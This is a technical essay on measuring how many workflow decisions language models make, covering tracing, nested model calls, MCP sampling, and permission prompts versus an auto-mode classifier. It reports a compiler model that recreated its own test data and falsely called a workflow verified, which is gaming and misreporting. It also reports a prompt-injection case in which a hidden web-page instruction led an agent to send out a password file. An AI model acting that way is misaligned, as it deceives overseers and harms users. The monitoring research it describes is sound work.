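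The second reviewer was right about three of the four types, since a model call already has a span that identifies it as one. The exception is "decision", because a branch in code has no span of its own. But anyone measuring model share with nadeemc2's proposed definition would have counted choices made by a model as choices made by code. The definition covered points where the workflow picks what comes next without calling a model or a tool, and its examples included choosing the next speaker in a group of AG2 agents and handing a task to another agent in OpenAI's toolkit. In AG2 a model chooses the next speaker by default, and in OpenAI's toolkit a model initiates the handoff much as it would call a tool.

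The later *Proposal*, by a user called slovingu8688-beep, suggests a standard event for recording that a system considered an action and deliberately held back. It argues that auditors sometimes need evidence of this. If the invoice workflow holds a payment, an ordinary trace shows no payment, just as it would if the run had crashed before paying. The proposal was still awaiting triage in January 2026.

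### A decision record

A company that wants to count decisions currently has to add its own fields. The fields below are a proposal and are not part of any standard. They overlap with Solozobov's format for governance records, but leave out most of the information that is needed for an audit but not for counting decisions.

| Field | Contents | Entry for the approval threshold |
|---|---|---|
| `decision.id` | Name of the decision point, the same as in the design file | `approval_threshold` |
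| `decision.item` | What the decision is about | Invoice 5521 |
| `decision.maker` | Rule, model, person or unknown | Rule |
| `decision.options` | The possible outcomes, or "open" | Approval needed, not needed |
| `decision.choice` | The outcome | Not needed |
| `decision.version` | Version of the rule, or the model and prompt | Threshold rule, version 7 |
| `decision.inputs` | Earlier decisions whose results this one used | `extract_fields` |
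| `decision.approver` | The person who decided or approved | Empty |
| `decision.override` | The original choice and its maker, if somebody or something replaced it | Empty |

Each decision gets its own span, and any model or tool calls made to reach it become child spans. This avoids the duplication that the reviewers of pull request 2247 complained about, because the decision span records the outcome and who or what made it, while the model's span records the call. When one call settles two decisions, such as the invoice fields and the expense category, its span can go under the first decision, and the second can point to it with an OpenTelemetry span link.

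The version field should record the model that produced the response, which may differ from the model the workflow requested. In OpenTelemetry's example, the request names "gpt-4" and the response comes from a dated version, "gpt-4-0613". The field should also record the prompt version, since editing a prompt can change a model's decisions as much as editing a threshold changes a rule's.

Workflows should record a model's choices as short labels wherever possible. OpenTelemetry's conventions make recording a model's input and output text optional, because that text often contains personal data. Many companies leave it off, so their traces show that a model answered but not what it answered. A company can count a choice from a label such as "not needed" without storing the invoice. Extraction is harder to record this way because it produces a set of values, and a company may prefer to store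 a reference to them.

The invoice workflow needs only eight short additions, but adding these records by hand to every branch of a large system would be tedious. For a large system, it makes sense to start with the decisions that move money, deny someone something or contact a customer, and to state with the published figure that the count covers only those.

### Attributing the decisions in one run

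Once the records exist, a short program can do the count. The version below uses the attribution rule from the model-share entry and checks the maker field against the calls beneath the decision.

```
attribute(trace, design, reviewed_tools):
    records = {}
    for span in trace, ordered by start time:
        if span is a decision and has a choice:
            records[span.id, span.item] = span    # a repeat replaces the earlier attempt

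    tally = {rule: 0, model: 0, person: 0, unknown: 0}
    for d in records:
        tally[maker(d, reviewed_tools)] += 1
    for point in design that this run must have reached:
        if point has no record:
            tally[unknown] += 1
    return tally

maker(d, reviewed_tools):
    inside = all spans below d or linked to it, stopping at other decisions
    if d.maker is person and d.approver is set:
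        return person
    if d.maker is model and inside has a model call:
        return model
    if d.maker is rule:
        hidden = inside has a model call, and d.override is empty
        opaque = inside has a tool that is not in reviewed_tools
        if not hidden and not opaque:
            return rule
    return unknown
```

The reviewed list contains tools that someone has confirmed do not call a model. The exception for overrides covers filters, where a rule replaces the model's answer and so has a model call beneath it.

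Here is an invented trace of the invoice for 1,200 that the model reads as 900. The last column shows the choice, or what happened in the call.

```
pay_invoice
  decision file_type             rule     PDF
  decision extract_fields        model    amount 900, and three other fields
    chat                                  times out
    chat                                  returns four fields
  decision duplicate_check       rule     new
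  decision expense_category      model    office supplies
    chat                                  returns a category
  decision vendor_match          rule     supplier 114
    execute_tool match_vendor             returns 114
  decision approval_threshold    rule     not needed
  decision pay_or_hold           rule     pay
```

The program finds seven decisions with a choice. The file type, duplicate check, approval threshold and final payment are labeled "rule" and have no calls beneath them, so they count as rules. Extraction and the expense category are labeled "model", and each has a model call beneath it. Extraction has two calls because the first timed out, but it still counts as one model decision. Vendor matching is labeled "rule", but it uses a tool that nobody has reviewed, so the program returns "unknown".

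Next, the program checks for gaps. The threshold decision was "not needed", so the design doesn't require a human approval on this run, and nothing is missing. If the decision had been "needed" and the trace contained no approval, the program would have added an unknown decision rather than leave it out, because an auditor would want to find a missing approval.

Of the seven decisions, rules made four, models made two, people made none, and the source of one is unknown. The model share for this invoice is therefore at least two in seven, or 28.6 percent, and would be three in seven, or 42.9 percent, if the vendor tool uses a model. Without decision records, an analyst would see only three model calls and one tool call, and might conclude that the model did three-quarters of the work.

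The program can detect a maker field that contradicts the trace, but not a model call missing from the trace. If ordinary code contacts a model and nobody has set up a span for the call, the program will count the decision as a rule. An approver's name is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only that the software recorded a person's approval.

### Linking decisions to their inputs

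In the trace above, extraction and the approval threshold are both direct children of the root span. The trace shows that one came before the other, but only the `decision.inputs` field shows that the threshold used the misread amount. Spans nest according to which operation started which, but data often passes between operations that didn't start each other.

Researchers who track how scientific results were produced have a standard for recording that history, the World Wide Web Consortium's PROV. It describes a history in terms of entities, such as files or values; activities, which use entities and generate new ones; and agents, the people, organizations or programs responsible for the activities. "Agent" is a broader term here than elsewhere in this field. PROV-AGENT (Souza et al., 2025) extends the standard to systems built on language models. It treats prompts and responses as entities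 and model and tool calls as activities, and connects them to the rest of the workflow.

For the misread invoice, the chain would look like this:

```
scanned invoice → used by extraction → generated "amount 900"
"amount 900"    → used by threshold check → generated "approval not needed"
"approval not needed" → used by final rule → generated the payment
```

An auditor can trace a payment back to the model's response and then to the scan, but tracing forward from the response is often more useful. If the company learns that one version of the model misreads a certain supplier's invoices, it can list every payment that depended on an amount from that version. A span tree can't support that search reliably, and `decision.inputs` supports it only where engineers have filled in the field.

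The links also help explain a change in the share. When engineers move the comparison with 1,000 from a prompt into code, the branch is counted as decided by a rule, but it is still linked to the model's output. A company could also publish the share of decisions that depend directly or indirectly on a model output. For this invoice, that share would be at least six in seven, because only the choice of file type uses nothing the model produced. That share barely changes when engineers convert later steps to code, so it is mainly useful for finding the few decisions that don't depend on a model.

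PROV-AGENT records that the threshold check used the amount, but not whether a different amount would have changed the outcome. Finding that out requires the kind of replay Hu and colleagues suggest.

### Runs that split in two

A run often involves several programs, and it stays in a single trace only if each program passes the trace ID and the current span ID to the next. If a message queue or an outside service drops these IDs, the next program starts a new trace, so the run for one invoice appears as two.

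Human approvals are especially likely to split one run into two traces, because the program ends after sending the request and a manager responds two days later in a different application. Suppose this happens to all 100 of the monthly invoices that need approval. The company now has 1,100 traces instead of 1,000, and the measured share of runs that use a model falls from 100 to 91 percent because the second half of each split run contains no model call. The share of executed decisions stays correct as long as the analyst includes both halves. If the approval application sends no traces, the 100 decisions by people disappear from the data, and the workflow seems to run without human involvement.

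Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans* describes a milder case in that widely used website software. The data contains everything needed to connect a user's conversation to the agents and sub-agents that handled it, but the connections are recorded only as prefixes in a free-form list of tags. Any program that rebuilds the run has to know the prefixes and parse them. The link from a sub-agent to the agent that called it was added only in July 2026, so earlier runs may lack it.

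Newer OpenTelemetry conventions for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, should reduce this problem because they include a way to pass the trace's identifiers from the caller to the tool. Wang warns that not every implementation uses these conventions. The simplest protection is to put a business identifier, such as the invoice number, in every decision record. An analyst can then rejoin the halves of a broken trace, which is the main reason for the `decision.item` field.

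### Retries counted twice

Model calls fail often enough that most workflows retry them automatically. Tang and colleagues found retry settings in 1,854 places in the n8n templates. If 10% of extractions time out and run again, the invoice workflow makes 2,100 model calls a month for the same 2,000 model decisions. In a week when the provider's service is unreliable, the number of calls could double, and a share based on calls would rise even though the model was making no more decisions.

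A single call can also appear more than once without any retry, because the agent toolkit, the provider's software and a general web traffic monitor may each record a span for it. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) recommends one span per logical call, so the attempts and layers behind one request should not each look like a separate request. A quick test is to run one invoice by hand and compare the number of model calls it should make with the number in the trace.

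Counting decision records instead of calls removes most of these duplicates, but not those created when the whole workflow runs twice. Queues sometimes deliver the same message again after a crash, and the second run gets a new trace with a full set of decisions. The analyst can find these duplicates by searching for the same invoice number and decision in two traces. The analyst should keep the record whose outcome took effect, which is usually the later one unless the first run had already paid. The discarded runs should go in a separate total, since frequent double payments are a more urgent problem than the workflow's model share.

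### Samples that keep mostly failed runs

Storing every trace of a busy system is expensive, so companies usually keep a sample. Choosing runs at random as they begin gives a fair estimate of the share, though a small sample may contain few of the rare runs. Another method, tail sampling, decides whether to keep a run after it has finished. Engineers often set it to keep every run that failed or was unusually slow, plus a few percent of the rest. This is useful for debugging but tends to overstate the model's share, because the runs that go wrong are often unfamiliar cases, which many workflows send to a model.

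Suppose a workflow has 10,000 runs a month. In the 9,500 that succeed, a model makes one of the ten decisions in each run. In the 500 that fail, an agent has usually taken over, and a model makes 15 of the 20 decisions. The company keeps the traces of every failed run and 5 percent of the successful ones.

| | Successful runs | Failed runs | Decisions | By a model | Model share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
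| All runs | 9,500 | 500 | 105,000 | 17,000 | 16.2% |
| Stored sample | 475 | 500 | 14,750 | 7,975 | 54.1% |

A model makes more than half of the decisions in the stored traces, but fewer than one in six across all runs. The stored traces can also show a false trend. If the company later keeps 20 percent of successful runs, the model's share in the stored traces will drop from 54 to 32 percent without any change to the workflow. The stored traces can also understate the model's share if most failures happen in coded steps before any model runs.

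The company can correct for this by weighting each stored run by one divided by its chance of being kept. Each successful run then counts as 20 runs and each failed run as one, so the 475 successes count as 9,500 and the share is again 16.2 percent. This works only if the company has recorded each trace's chance of being kept, and it can't account for kinds of runs that the sampler never keeps. The company should record the chance when it stores the trace, because the settings change and the old ones may be forgotten.

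Random sampling at the start of a run can also be skewed. OpenTelemetry asks developers to set certain fields when a span begins, including the operation type and requested model, because samplers may use them. An engineer who wants to study model behavior might then keep every trace that starts with a model call and a tenth of the others, which would skew the sample as much as favoring failures would.

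Honeycomb, which sells trace storage and analysis, advises its customers not to sample their generative-AI data at all. It has an obvious interest in storing more data, but the advice is sound for anyone investigating individual model decisions. It helps in measuring the model share only if the customer also keeps every run that used no model. If a customer keeps all the runs with a model but only 5 percent of the runs without one, the share will look much higher than it is.

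Counting decisions separately from the traces takes less storage. Whenever a workflow makes a decision, it can add one to a running total for that decision point and maker, before any sampling. OpenTelemetry supports such counters, and the company stores only a few totals a minute instead of a record for every run. Engineers can then sample the traces for debugging, with whatever bias they find useful. The program above would still have to run on a random subset of complete traces to check that decisions are counted under the right makers.

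## Finding model judgment inside tool calls and generated code

The counting program could not attribute vendor matching in the invoice trace, because the decision was labeled "rule" but nobody had reviewed the tool behind it. Suppose an engineer now reads the tool's code and finds that it first looks for the supplier's name in a list of known names and spellings. If the name isn't there, the tool sends it to a language model with a few similar suppliers and returns the one the model picks. Last month the model picked the supplier for 400 of the 1,000 invoices.

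A model therefore made 2,400 of the month's 7,100 decisions, so the model share was 33.8 percent, not the 28.2 percent calculated from the labels. The ordinary trace did not show this, because it contained a tool call that returned "supplier 114" and would have looked the same if the tool had found the name in a table. A model call made inside a tool is called a nested model call.

### Other places to look

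Nested calls are the most common way for a count to miss model judgment, but there are others:

| Where the judgment is | What the caller's trace usually shows | What the model settles |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a tool | One tool call | The tool's answer |
| In a sub-agent offered as a tool | One tool call, perhaps a long one | Whatever the sub-agent was free to choose |
| In a search ranker or classifier | A search or a lookup | Which results or label the next step receives |
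| In the inputs to a tool | A tool call | What the tool searches for, changes or pays |
| In code that a model wrote earlier | An ordinary step, or nothing | The rule that applies to every later run |

Claude Code's tool for reading web pages contains a nested model call. According to *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), the agent gives the tool an address and a question. The tool fetches the page, converts it to simple text, trims it if it is long, and has Haiku, a small, fast model, answer the question. The agent receives only the answer, so it has no way of knowing about a warning on the page if Haiku leaves it out.

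A sub-agent may make dozens of choices before it returns anything. Claude Code runs most of its sub-agents in the background and, as Anthropic explains, shows their permission requests in the user's main session, labeled with the sub-agent's name. The user sees the actions that need permission but not the choices that led to them.

Search rankers and classifiers are often small models that nobody in the company considers AI. A ranker that picks ten documents out of ten thousand strongly influences what an agent concludes, yet the trace shows only a search. Many rankers give the same output for the same input, but they are still models, so they don't count as fixed logic. A company can reasonably count only language models if it says so next to the figure. Otherwise, two companies with identical workflows could publish quite different shares with no explanation.

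A tool that contains only ordinary code can also carry out a model's judgment. If an agent calls a payment tool with an amount of 1,200, the tool pays 1,200, and the amount matters far more than the choice of tool. Anyone who sorts steps by type of tool will misclassify this payment as code. A decision record avoids this mistake by listing the amount as a model output.

### MCP sampling and its deprecation

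The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a feature that makes some nested calls visible to the caller. In MCP, a program that offers tools is a server, and the application that uses them is a client. A server that needs a model's answer partway through a tool call can ask the client to get one, which the protocol calls sampling. For vendor matching, it would work like this:

1. The client calls the vendor-matching tool.
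2. The server replies that it needs more input, and includes a prompt asking which of five suppliers fits the name.
3. The client can show the prompt to a person, who may edit or refuse it. It then sends the prompt to a model.
4. The client calls the tool again, with the model's answer attached.
5. The server returns the supplier.

Model Context Protocol's *Sampling*, the official specification, recommends but does not require that a person always be able to refuse such a request. The server doesn't need its own account with a model provider. It can suggest a model, but the client chooses one, and the answer includes that model's name. The client therefore has the prompt, the model's name and the answer, which is nearly everything a decision record needs.

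The second and fourth steps are new. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that servers used to send sampling requests to the client while the tool call was still open. Now one use of the tool can produce two tool calls with a model call between them. An analyst who looks for model calls only beneath the tool's span would probably miss the one between the two tool calls, and might count the tool twice. A single decision span around all three calls prevents both mistakes.

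A model call can be missing from the trace even when the client handles it. Alov's *We traced an MCP server calling an LLM* describes a summarizing tool that took 2.1 seconds, including 1.8 seconds for a model call made through sampling. Alov's tracing library automatically recorded the tool call but not the model call, because the library attaches itself when a developer registers a tool, and the sampling request is a line of code inside that tool. To record the model call, the developer has to wrap that line by hand.

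The Model Context Protocol's maintainers deprecated sampling in the version dated July 28, 2026. They may remove it in any version released on or after July 28, 2027. The official registry, *Deprecated Features* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), lists the replacement as "Integrate directly with LLM provider APIs".

Sampling will keep working for at least twelve months, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But the old function for requesting a model's answer fails on a connection using the new version, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation for Python developers, because the server can no longer start a request of its own. Servers that rely on that function have to adopt the newer exchange or stop using sampling.

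In *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (SEP-2577), Van Gent (2026) gives three reasons for deprecating sampling. It is hard to implement properly, because a client needs human approval, a way to choose models, security checks and support for models that call further tools. Few clients had adopted it since its introduction in November 2024. And servers can call model providers directly, which gives them full control over the model and its settings. Van Gent also argues that removing sampling improves security, since a malicious server could use it to inject instructions into the client's model or extract data.

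Here is what the client's trace of one vendor match might contain before and after a server makes the recommended change:

```
Through sampling
  execute_tool match_vendor     returns "input required"
  chat                          picks supplier 114
  execute_tool match_vendor     returns supplier 114

Direct call to a provider
  execute_tool match_vendor     returns supplier 114
```

If the vendor tool had used sampling for its 400 difficult names, a careful count would have given a model share of 33.8 percent. After the change, a count based on the "rule" label would give 28.2 percent, 5.6 points lower, although a model would still decide the same 400 cases. The client could also no longer read or refuse the prompts, and the supplier names would go to a provider that the client's owner didn't choose and may not know about.

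Van Gent concludes that deprecation creates no new security concerns, and the proposal doesn't discuss this loss of visibility. The omission seems like an oversight, though probably a small one. Few clients supported sampling, so most servers that needed a model must already have been calling one directly. The same release documents how to carry trace identifiers from client to server, which gives a cooperative server another way to make its model calls visible.

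### Five checks for nested calls

To find model calls inside tools, engineers should first list every tool the workflow can use, including those no recent run has called. For each tool, they record who operates it, which version is running, whether anyone in the company can read its code, and which decisions use its answers. They can search readable code for model providers' libraries and web addresses, but this misses tools that reach a model through another service. The list also goes out of date whenever an owner changes a tool. MCP sampling, in which a server asks the client to run a model, is easier to rule out because the client has to declare support for it on each request. If the company's client never declares support, the servers it connects to shouldn't be using sampling, but they may still be calling model providers directly.

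Next, the company can require suppliers to declare any model use in tools whose code it can't read. Beyond a yes or no, the company needs to know which requests involve a model, which model it is, whether the model determines the result or only rewords it, and how much notice the supplier will give before changing any of this. Ideally, every response would include a field showing whether a model ran, because only that would reveal the 400 cases in vendor matching. If the supplier says only that the tool "may use AI", the number could be anywhere between zero and 1,000. Declarations also miss model use that the supplier doesn't know about, such as a model inside a service it buys from another company, and a supplier might not think to mention a ranker it has used for ten years.

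The third check is to pass the trace's identifiers to each server. Model Context Protocol's documentation gives the standard names for these identifiers in a request. According to its *OpenTelemetry* page, client and server spans join automatically if both sides use the official Python toolkit, although a server's developer can turn tracing off. Other setups need more work. Documentation from Langfuse, which makes tracing software, describes separate client and server traces as the default.

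Connecting the traces helps only if the server's owner cooperates. In AI Engineer's *Tracing MCP Agents Across the Client–Server Boundary*, an account of a 2025 conference talk, Benjamin Eckel of the software company Dylibso compares a third party's page-fetching server with the developer's own. The third-party server appears in the trace as a single opaque span. The developer's server can show its web requests, which took about 350 milliseconds in Eckel's example, and then the conversion of the page to text. For this detail, the server must create spans, accept the client's identifiers, and send its spans to the same place as the client's. Even then, the model call needs its own span, as Alov's example showed.

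Engineers can then compare the traces with the model provider's bills and the company's network logs. Suppose the invoice traces contain 2,100 model calls for the month, including retries. If the vendor tool uses the company's account, the provider's usage records will show 2,500. Giving each tool its own access key would show which tool made the extra 400 calls. This is the most convincing of the five checks because the provider has a good reason to record every call.

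It works only for calls the company pays for. If a supplier runs the tool and pays for the model, the company sees only traffic to the supplier. A model on the company's own hardware produces no provider bill, and charges for a model built into a cloud database may be listed as database use. Network logs can show when a server contacted a provider, but usually not what it sent.

The last check is to send a tool identical inputs many times, preferably in a test environment, and see whether the answers vary. Fixed logic should give the same answer as long as its data hasn't changed. Matching answers don't rule out a model, though, because many models give the same answer almost every time. If a model departs from its usual answer 2 percent of the time, there is about a two-thirds chance that 20 repeats will all match. Some models are set up to give identical answers, and some tools store earlier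 answers and reuse them. Variation doesn't prove that a tool uses a model either, since someone may have updated the supplier list between two calls.

A tester who sends only names from the supplier list will never trigger the model in the vendor tool. Misspelled and abbreviated names are a better test, and recording how long each answer takes also helps. If known names take 20 milliseconds and unfamiliar ones take two seconds, the tool may be calling a model for the unfamiliar names, but it may also be running a slow search of a larger database.

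### Tracing at the level of the operating system

On machines the company controls, software can also detect model calls from outside the application, so developers don't have to add spans. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with eBPF, a technology for running small, restricted programs inside the Linux kernel. One program attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic, which lets it read prompts and answers as plain text. Another records system actions, such as opening a file or starting a program.

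AgentSight then links each model answer to the actions that followed from it. It uses three clues: whether the agent's process started the program that acted, whether the action came within a fraction of a second of the answer, and whether file names or commands in the answer reappear in the action. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page made a programming agent send a password file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37, and a second model flagged the sequence as an attack. Monitoring increased the running time of three programming tasks by an average of 2.9 percent.

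AgentSight should catch the vendor tool's model calls if the agent started the tool as a process on the same machine. It would miss them if the tool server had been started separately, because it tracks only the agent's process and that process's descendants. It also has to recognize the encryption library a program uses, and it can't monitor activity inside a supplier's servers. Because it reads prompts in plain text, its records may contain everything on the invoices, so the company has to protect them as carefully as the invoices themselves.

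AgentSight also loses the connection when an agent writes a script that runs hours later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by labeling each file with the model interaction that led an agent to write it. The label passes to any program that later opens or runs the file. In one test, an agent wrote a malicious script and scheduled it to run every hour. AgentLoupe linked the script's network connection to the original interaction, even though the system's scheduler, not the agent, had started the script.

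The same method could show that an ordinary business rule came from a model. So far the evidence is two case studies, and Bao and colleagues have not measured how often AgentLoupe misses a link or creates a false one. AgentLoupe slowed three programming tasks by 4.5 to 8 percent. Its labels are stored in the kernel of one machine, so a script copied to another server through a code repository would presumably lose its label. Many business rules reach production that way.

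### Reporting a range

Some tools will still be unknown after all these checks. If the company had learned nothing about vendor matching, all 1,000 of those decisions would be unknown, and the correct report would be a range:

lowest share = known model decisions ÷ all decisions = 2,000 ÷ 7,100 = 28.2%

highest share = (known model decisions + unknown decisions) ÷ all decisions = 3,000 ÷ 7,100 = 42.3%

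The other measures change too:

| Measure | By the labels | With the 400 nested decisions | If the tool is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions executed | 28.2% | 33.8% | 28.2% to 42.3% |
| Model decisions per invoice | 2 | 2.4 | 2 to 3 |
| Decision points where a model can decide | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 2 or 3 of 8 |
| Runs with at least one model decision | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The uncertainty in this range comes from ignorance about the tool, so processing another 10,000 invoices would not narrow it as it would a confidence interval. The midpoint, 35.2 percent, isn't an estimate, because there is no reason to think the tool uses a model half the time.

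Checking a small sample can narrow the range a lot. Suppose engineers pick 50 invoices at random, check the tool server's network log for each, and find that a model ran for 20 of them. The 95 percent interval for the share of invoices on which the tool runs a model is then about 28 to 54 percent, which puts the model share of the whole workflow between about 32 and 36 percent.

A company that reports a range also can't support some claims of progress. If it replaces the unknown tool with its own lookup code, which calls no model, the reported share will go from "28.2 to 42.3 percent" to exactly 28.2 percent. The true share may have fallen by anywhere from zero to 14.1 points. The company knows more about its workflow than before, but it can't say how much model judgment it removed unless it finds out what the old tool did.

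### Rules that a model wrote

A model-written rule is fixed logic whose content a model chose when somebody built the workflow. Running the rule involves no model call, so tracing won't find one. In a count of decisions made at run time, it is the same as any other rule, though people can reasonably disagree about whether a measure of model judgment should also include the model's choices in writing it.

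There is a good case for not counting a rule as model judgment just because a model wrote it. An engineer can read the rule before it runs, and the same input will give the same result each time. García-Carrasco and colleagues say much the same of their compiled workflows, where a reviewer can see every operation, every permitted answer and the step that follows each one, though they add that this doesn't make a workflow correct. The rule also keeps working if the provider withdraws the model that wrote it. And models now write so much software that treating all of it as model judgment would push the share of many workflows toward 100 percent, and the figure would no longer distinguish a script from an agent.

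The argument against this is that perhaps no person chose the rule. Suppose an accountant asks a coding agent to block duplicate invoices, and the agent writes a check that compares the supplier and the invoice number. One supplier restarts its numbering every January, so the check blocks its first invoices of the year. No person decided that two invoices from the same supplier with the same number must be duplicates whatever their dates. The model chose that definition, and a reviewer confirmed that the code ran.

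A model can also mistake an incidental detail of its examples for a general rule, as in the alarm and song workflows that García-Carrasco and colleagues compiled from a single trace. Those workflows failed most of the new instances but passed 59 and 54 of 80 individual checks. Reviewers can easily miss such partial failures, especially if they try an example close to the original.

Tests don't help much if the model that wrote the rule also controls what the tests run against. In an early experiment, the same researchers asked the compiler to build the workflow that follows musical artists and to check it in a working copy of the app. The compiler instead recreated the artists it had seen in the traces, ran the workflow against that copy, and reported the workflow as verified. The check was bound to succeed because the workflow and the data came from the same traces. Anyone who read only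 the report would have seen a deterministic workflow that had passed its test.

The researchers fixed this by adding a requirement to the specification that any value an operation returns must come from the real system. All their published results come from versions made under the final specification. In another compilation, the workflow made every change correctly and read the account again to confirm them, but it never told the system that the task was complete, so the task remained unfinished in the system. The traces contained that final message, but the compiler had not treated it as part of the job.

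These cases show that "verified" is a weak label when the compiler supplies the rule, the data and the verdict. A better check uses test cases that weren't available to the compiler, on a system it can't alter, with a person or a separate program determining the right result. The network log also helps, because a workflow that never contacts the music app during its test can't have been tested on it. The cases don't show that models write worse rules than people do, since programmers also write tests that can't fail.

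The best solution is to count model-written rules separately. They remain fixed logic in the model share, but the decision record gets one more field for the rule's origin:

| Origin | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Person | A person chose the rule's content, even if a model typed the code |
| Model, adopted | A model chose the content, and a named person accepted it as the company's rule |
| Model, not adopted | A model chose the content, and nobody is on record as having accepted it |
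| Unknown | Nobody can establish who chose it |

Adopting a rule takes more than approving the code. The head of accounts also has to agree that invoices with the same supplier and number are duplicates, so someone has to explain the rule to them in plain language. That discussion would probably have uncovered the January problem.

Suppose a coding agent wrote both the duplicate check and the list of spellings that vendor matching uses for the 600 names it recognizes. Those rules accounted for 1,600 of the month's 7,100 decisions. The company would report that a model made 33.8 percent of decisions at run time and that model-written rules accounted for another 22.5 percent. It should keep the two shares separate because they call for different safeguards. The company has to keep monitoring a model that decides afresh on each invoice, but it can review a fixed rule thoroughly once and again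 whenever the rule or its circumstances change.

Code repositories can supply some of the evidence, since many coding agents add their names to the commits they make. But commit records don't identify code that somebody copied from a chat window, and they rarely show whether the person or the model chose a particular threshold.

### Recital 12 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses a similar distinction to help define an AI system. Under Recital 12, the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company. A system falls outside the definition if it consists only of rules such as a condition, chosen by an accountant and coded by a programmer, that payments over 1,000 need approval.

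The word "solely" makes it hard to apply this exclusion to a model-written rule. If a model chose the condition and a person only approved it, the person arguably didn't define it alone. The company has a stronger case if a named person adopted the rule, but the recital leaves unclear whether accepting somebody else's rule counts as defining it.

A script that falls outside the exclusion isn't necessarily an AI system. Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs. The compiled song workflow applies a fixed comparison to each release date and doesn't appear to infer anything in that sense. But under recital 12, inference includes the ability to derive models or algorithms from data, which fairly describes what the compiler did with its traces. The more natural reading is that the compiler is an AI system and the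 finished script isn't, but the wording is open to argument, and a recital guides the interpretation of a law without creating obligations.

The invoice workflow can't use the exclusion in any case, because a model reads every invoice. The question matters for workflows where engineers have removed every run-time model call, such as the 45 percent of runs in Malik's system. A company that calls such a workflow ordinary software would have a stronger case if it could show that people defined the rules, and a model share of zero isn't evidence that they did.

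## Checking that decisions credited to people were made by them

The count for the invoice workflow includes 100 decisions a month credited to a person, because a manager has to approve every invoice over 1,000. For each one, the trace contains the manager's name, the time and the word "approved". It would look the same whether the manager checked the invoice against the order, glanced at the supplier's name or clicked through a dozen requests during a phone call. An approval in the trace shows only that somebody using the manager's account clicked a button, so the company needs other evidence that the manager made the decision.

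A step is a decision point only if it could have come out differently. If the manager would approve any invoice, the approval doesn't belong in the count. Removing it raises the model share only slightly, from 33.8 percent to 34.3 percent, or 2,400 of the remaining 7,000 decisions when the nested calls in vendor matching are included. But the share of money that the company pays without a person's judgment rises from 35 percent to 100 percent.

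When a person approves a model's proposed action without reading it, the model has in practice decided both what to do and whether to allow it. Programming agents generate very large numbers of these approvals.

### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

By default, Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check called auto mode would replace most of these requests by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives as one reason that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts.

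Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to see whether people were reading the permission prompts. The testers worked on code in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded whether each tester approved, and Anthropic compared the answers with those of auto mode's classifier, a model that decides whether to block an action.

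The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent, and the classifier caught 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also published how often one caught a command that the other missed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

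Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the later figure may reflect a different mix of testers.

Anthropic published these figures while justifying a product change. It sells the agent and reports that business customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25 percent more pull requests. The testers also had less at stake than developers working on their own code, so 13.6 percent may be too low for ordinary users. Still, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and a modest difference in motivation would not explain a gap this wide.

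The classifier's false alarms matter too, because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent on this test. Anthropic's earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by employees. It also reports that the classifier was weaker on ambiguous cases and missed 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

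Its comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence than the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The harm ratings also came from a model.

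### How the new default changes the count

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. In October, Anthropic said it would also make auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans. Users can switch back, and Claude Code returns to asking for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

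Take 100 actions that would each have required a person's approval under the old default. The agent chose every action and the user approved or rejected it, so a model made 100 of the 200 decisions, or 50 percent. Under the design in Anthropic's earlier account, a rule lets through edits to files inside the project, and the classifier judges most other actions that could cause damage. If 30 of the 100 actions are such edits, the result looks like this:

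| | By a model | By a rule | By a person | Model share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50% |
| Auto mode | 170 | 30 | 0 | 85% |

The model share rises by 35 points and the person's share falls to zero, while the measured rate of catching dangerous commands rises from 13.6 to 89 percent. In the system that Kolluri and colleagues tested, the model share fell because coded policies replaced some of the approvals. People approved fewer actions in both cases, but the model share rose only in the first, where a model rather than code took over the approvals.

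The 50 percent figure probably overstated people's share of the decisions. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Once a user clicks "don't ask again", a rule approves every later command of that kind. If the rule covers any Python program, it covers almost anything the agent might write, so the person's one approval lets the model decide what to run from then on.

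Users who read the prompts also learn what the agent is doing, which the catch rate doesn't measure. A user who has approved 60 sensible commands and refused one may notice that the agent has misunderstood the job, even though no single command was dangerous.

### Time spent on each approval

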